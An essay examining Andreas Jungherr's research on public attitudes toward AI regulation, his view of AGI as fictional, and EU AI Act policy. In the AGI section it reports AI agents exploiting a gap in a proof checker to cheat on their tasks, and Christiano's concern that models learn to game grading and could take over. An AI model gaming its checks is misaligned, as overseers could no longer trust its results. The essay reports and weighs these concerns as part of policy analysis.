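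The authors' main explanation builds on the third-person effect, the belief that messages influence other people more than oneself. Respondents in both countries showed it. Americans rated campaigns' influence on voters in general at 4.44 and on themselves at 3.69, while the Taiwanese ratings were 4.83 and 4.25. In a sample that mirrors the population, the two averages should be about equal if everyone judged correctly. The gap therefore suggests that people overestimate others' susceptibility, underestimate their own, or both.

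The countries differed in how these beliefs related to support for regulation. In the US, support was 0.31 points higher for each extra point of perceived influence on others, and 0.08 points lower for each extra point of perceived influence on oneself. Support was therefore strongest among Americans who thought that campaigns sway other people but not themselves.

In Taiwan, the two beliefs reinforced each other, and support was highest among people who thought that campaigns strongly influence both others and themselves. Researchers call this a second-person effect. The authors had predicted it for both countries, following a South Korean study of fake news, but found it only in Taiwan.

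They suggest that the difference reflects how each country debated AI. Americans mostly heard about misuse of AI by domestic opponents, so they could see it as a problem with the other side. This would fit the finding that both Democrats and Republicans supported regulation more than people without a party did. In Taiwan, the debate centred on disinformation from China, which threatens everyone. Supporters of the governing camp saw themselves as the main target of this disinformation and favoured regulation more than people without a party did, while supporters of the opposition did not.

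In both the United States and Taiwan, people who saw AI as risky wanted more regulation. Americans who saw benefits in AI wanted slightly less regulation, while Taiwanese who saw benefits wanted slightly more. One possible reason is that both hopes and fears about AI rest on a belief that it is powerful.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues came up with these explanations after seeing the results and did not test them. They state that their data cannot establish causes. The questions about influence also concerned political campaigns in general and did not mention AI, so an American who worries about television advertising would count as someone who sees others as easily swayed.

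The public summaries are less cautious or less informative than the article. In October 2025, Jungherr told his Bluesky followers that it examines "when and why" people support stronger regulation, although a survey of this kind can only suggest reasons. The notice on the University of Bamberg's website reprints the abstract by Rauchfleisch and colleagues. The abstract refers to "psychological dispositions" but does not mention the third-person effect or the contrast with Taiwan, so general readers miss the most interesting finding.

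### Do these attitudes predict behaviour?

In *Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (2024), the first version of their US campaign study, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke found that people strongly object to campaigns that use AI to deceive, but that the parties responsible did not become much less popular. Voters may dislike a fake video and still prefer the party that made it to the alternative. If so, public opinion gives parties little reason to avoid deception.

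*Political Communication* published this work in 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns: Perceptions, Penalties, and Implications*. The earlier title had highlighted only the rise in support for a ban.

In the deliberation study, full-time workers expressed slightly more interest in taking part than other people, and having young children made no difference. These results are a warning sign, because people with less free time should find it harder to attend. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suspect that time and money matter little when people only imagine taking part, and more when they have to give up an evening.

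Experience may also change people's minds. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite a contrary finding from a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues, whose participants were more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation. But they reply that most people who receive an invitation have never tried AI-run deliberation, so first impressions determine who turns up. This is a good reason to take the penalty seriously. But a real invitation also mentions a topic, a date and perhaps a payment, any of which could matter more than who summarises the discussion. Researchers can't infer how many fewer people would attend from a 0.30-point drop in stated interest. To measure that, they would have to send real invitations, mention AI in a random half of them, and count who comes.

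## What does he say about fears of AI and about European regulation?

Jungherr thinks that Germany and Europe worry too much about the dangers of digital technology and too little about what they would lose by rejecting it. None of his known newsletter posts deals with risk or with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. He has made the argument in an interview, two journal articles and a few Bluesky posts, which are not entirely consistent with each other.

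### Why do societies fear some risks and ignore others?

In the 2025 bidt interview, Jungherr said he would like to pursue this question further. He said that Germans discuss digital media, the digital economy and AI very negatively, and forget that closing themselves off from new things is risky too. As an example, he said that businesses built on data never became big in Germany, and that this is why the country now has a problem with AI. He did not explain the link. One plausible explanation is that companies that already held large amounts of data had a head start. In his 2023 article on AI and democracy, Jungherr noted that companies now lead in applying AI and that AI had helped Google and Amazon dominate several industries.

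He told bidt that this was a very big question and did not answer it fully. *Foundational questions for the regulation of digital disinformation* (Jungherr, 2024) gives part of an answer by describing several groups that benefit from fear of digital media. Established news companies face digital competitors, and governments face platforms whose American and Chinese owners may ignore their demands. For both, a threat to democracy is a good argument for more control. Researchers attract attention and funding by stressing the threat, but not by finding small effects.

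Blaming technology also spares institutions from change. Jungherr told bidt that it is wrong to expect that switching off the platforms' algorithms would make populists lose votes. Some newer parties train their supporters to be loud online. Established parties would have to change their culture to do the same, and criticising foreign companies is easier.

This account explains who gains from a fear, but the fear can still be justified. It also doesn't explain why Germany would be more fearful than the United States, where newsrooms and researchers have similar incentives. The lost prosperity is even harder to check, because nobody can count the companies that were never founded. People may overlook this loss partly because those who would have worked at such companies don't know what they missed, while people harmed by a technology can complain.

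### Is artificial general intelligence still "largely fictional"?

Jungherr sees artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a clear example of a misplaced fear. In the 2023 article, he defines it as AI that can perceive, reason, decide and act by itself in varying contexts, at a human level or above. He calls it "supposedly imminent but largely fictional" in the abstract. He writes that the idea comes mostly from speculative fiction and bears little relation to existing systems or laboratory research. People who expect AGI are extrapolating from AI's success at specific tasks, which he considers a "category error" because those successes belong to narrow AI.

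This part of his argument is now out of date. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 that length was about one hour, mostly for software tasks. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A single model can now write prose, program and do advanced mathematics. These systems may still fall short of Jungherr's definition, which includes acting in varied surroundings.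 But their general ability developed from transformer models, which he had listed among the advances in narrow AI.

In 2023, Jungherr wrote that AGI was imaginary "at present", and that future developments were unknown and needed constant monitoring. He doesn't seem to have revised this view since, and the University of Bamberg's news of his publications, which runs to September 2025, lists no title that suggests he has. His planned book on AI governance would be a natural place to revise it.

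By contrasting real narrow AI with imaginary AGI, he also leaves little room for dangers that do not depend on AGI. In *100 KI-Agenten von Google*, published on the German engineering site ingenieur.de, Stockhausen (2026) described 100 AI agents working on mathematical proofs for Google DeepMind. One agent found a gap in the system that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes agents had cheated on every remaining task. Other agents exposed the fraud but could not stop it. This was a failure of AI alignment in the technical sense, in systems that already exist.

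Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, fears a much worse version of this. According to Forbes Australia (2026, *'Sock puppets'*), he warned an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He worries that models learn to game the grading because training rewards them for high scores. At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it. Cheating on proofs is far from a takeover, and the three-year figure is a judgement that no experiment can confirm. But the concern starts from behaviour researchers have observed, so it is hard to dismiss as derived from fiction.

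Jungherr's other point about AGI has held up better. He warned in 2023 that interested parties could use talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" to distract the public and regulators from ordinary questions, such as who gains from AI and who bears its risks. Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, makes a similar accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. This differs from the strategy of American cigarette executives, who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking with calls for more research.

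Some research also supports Jungherr's low opinion of the debate. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) summarises a review by Jascha Bareis and colleagues of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. But the risk could still be serious even if these papers argue for it poorly. The review also misses much of the relevant evidence, because evaluators such as METR publish many of their results outside journals.

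Warnings about extinction from AI do not seem to have distracted European lawmakers from its everyday harms, whatever AI companies intended. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated one such warning in her annual speech. But the law the EU later adopted mostly regulates ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and lending. The Commission had drafted the law's basic design in 2021, before the extinction debate took off, and legislators kept that design afterwards.

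### When does he think regulation is justified?

Jungherr does not oppose regulation in principle. In the 2024 article, he asks people who propose new rules against disinformation to show that the danger outweighs the harm the rules could do.

He gives several reasons to expect harm. Regulators must first decide what is false, which is difficult in a crisis, when the facts are still unclear. In practice, "true" may come to mean whatever agrees with the government. Regulators must also distinguish deliberate deception from honest mistakes, which is hard when many accounts are anonymous, and a hostile state can divide a society using accurate facts. Because "disinformation" is also an accusation, an authority that uses the label can look partisan. If platforms police speech for the state, both gain power over the citizens who are supposed to be able to challenge them.

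In the article's conclusion, Jungherr writes that it is fashionable to blame digital technology for overwhelming risks, most recently those of AI, and that such risks then justify "heroic regulatory interventions". He thinks the evidence for earlier fears about echo chambers, bots and psychological targeting turned out to be poor. In his view, hasty rules could stifle innovation and legitimate speech. But he also writes that playing down disinformation helps nobody, especially while states are running coordinated influence operations.

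It is hard to decide how much evidence to demand before acting. Kayser-Bril's cigarette executives also asked for more research, but they did so to gain time. Jungherr's case is different because the evidence that disinformation persuades large numbers of people is thin. However, the right amount of evidence depends on what happens if regulators wait too long. A parliament can repair the damage from a few more years of misleading posts, but perhaps not the loss of control over advanced AI. Someone who gives that outcome even a modest probability could accept Jungherr's standard of evidence for speech but reject it for the most capable models.

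Jungherr is more favorable to regulation in his 2023 article, where he calls for outside audits of what platforms' algorithms promote or hide, continuous auditing of AI systems that might discriminate, and effective oversight of AI companies by governments and civil society. He also accepts that regulators may need to intervene where AI allocates public services or replaces workers.

### What does the AI Act require?

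The AI Act contains much of what he asked for in 2023. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, approved it on 21 May 2024. As The EU AI Act Newsletter explained that month, the law is "risk-based", meaning it sets stricter rules for systems with more potential to harm society. It also aims to promote the development and adoption of trustworthy AI.

The Act bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and leaves most low-risk uses nearly free. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which lie between these extremes. Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional law, described the main ones:

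- Providers must repeatedly identify, evaluate and address foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- They must manage their data properly.
- They must keep logs of what the system does.

The same post criticised exceptions in the final text that could let dangerous systems avoid these duties. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models to document their models, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. People who publish deepfakes generally have to disclose that the content is artificial. Jungherr's February 2025 remark that compulsory AI labels lead onto thin ice suggests he has doubts about this requirement.

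The duties start at different times. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would postpone the high-risk rules:

| Part of the Act | Original start | Latest start under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 |
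| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The European Parliament adopted the Omnibus in June 2026. The last column gives the dates from the proposal, and negotiations may have changed some details. If the adopted version kept the postponement, the most demanding part of the Act does not yet apply in December 2026.

Observers disagree about how much has changed. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) complains of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". An earlier post on the same site, *European AI FOMO* (2026), describes an extraordinary shift toward deregulation in the Commission's digital policy and attributes it to a fear of missing out on AI. The two posts judge different things, since the earlier one covers proposals across EU digital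 law. A delay can also be a large concession even if the duties stay much the same.

Jungherr says that society ignores the danger of rejecting technology, but on the second post's reading, a fear of falling behind was shaping European policy by early 2026. His description may still fit the German public, but it fits EU policymakers less well than it did a few years ago.

### Did regulation make Europe dependent on the US and China?

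Jungherr made his strongest claim about Europe in a March 2025 Bluesky post announcing his interview with Portal für Politikwissenschaft. He wrote that "our" digital dependence on the US and China is also a consequence of "Regulierungslust", an appetite for regulation, which makes regulation one cause among several. Together with his remarks about missing data businesses, this suggests he thinks Europe should build its own capacity before it adds more rules, though he doesn't say so directly in either the post or the bidt interview.

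The AI Act cannot have caused much of this dependence, because its first provisions took effect only in February 2025, when American companies had already dominated search and social media for well over a decade. Companies may have held back in anticipation of the law, but that could explain only the last few years. Older rules are a more plausible cause, because Germany has had data protection laws since the 1970s, and these could in principle have discouraged data businesses from the start. A general remark about regulation cannot show whether they did. Researchers would have to compare similar industries under stricter and looser rules.

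The causation may also run the other way. In the 2024 article, Jungherr himself describes regulators who want control over communication systems that foreign companies own. A government without large domestic technology companies has few ways to influence foreign ones except through law. On this view, Europe regulates heavily partly because it depends on foreign companies, and cutting rules would not by itself reduce that dependence.

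In his 2024 report on European competitiveness for the Commission, Mario Draghi attributed Europe's lag partly to regulatory burdens, but he also stressed a fragmented single market and a shortage of capital for young companies. The founder of an AI company in Bamberg can face different languages, company laws and investors in each neighbouring country, and repealing the AI Act would not change that.

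Physical infrastructure is another limit. Germany wants to quadruple its computing power for AI by 2030, but *Zu wenig Strom für KI* (von Rekowski, 2026) reported in October that requests to connect data centres in Frankfurt, Berlin and eastern Germany far exceed the electricity grid's free capacity. Slow planning rules may have contributed to the shortage, but fear of AI did not. The Commission's plan for catching up has five pillars, which The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) lists as infrastructure, data, skills, adoption and simplification. Only simplification is mainly about reducing rules. This is compatible with Jungherr's "also", but it suggests that regulation is a smaller part of the problem than his emphasis implies.

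Other researchers argue that Europe needs firm enforcement and strategic innovation together, and reject the idea that it has to put industry first and rules second. Helberger, van Dijck and de Vreese make this case in an opinion piece for the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. They note that some AI and technology companies are pressing the EU for delay, and warn that without strong institutions European values could lose their influence on the technology. They write about democracy and power, but similar reasoning applies to severe risks such as loss of control. A regulator needs experts in advanced models and the computers to test them, and a continent with its own AI industry has more of both. Jungherr's 2023 article supports this by warning that public oversight weakens as the ability to examine AI critically moves into companies.

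The combination has its own drawback, because a European company near the frontier would be one more competitor with a reason to hurry and would probably lobby against strict safety rules at home. People who consider a takeover likely might therefore want Europe to invest in testing and enforcement before building larger models, the reverse of the order that Jungherr's remarks suggest.

Jungherr seems to have drawn no published reply by name on AGI or on European regulation.
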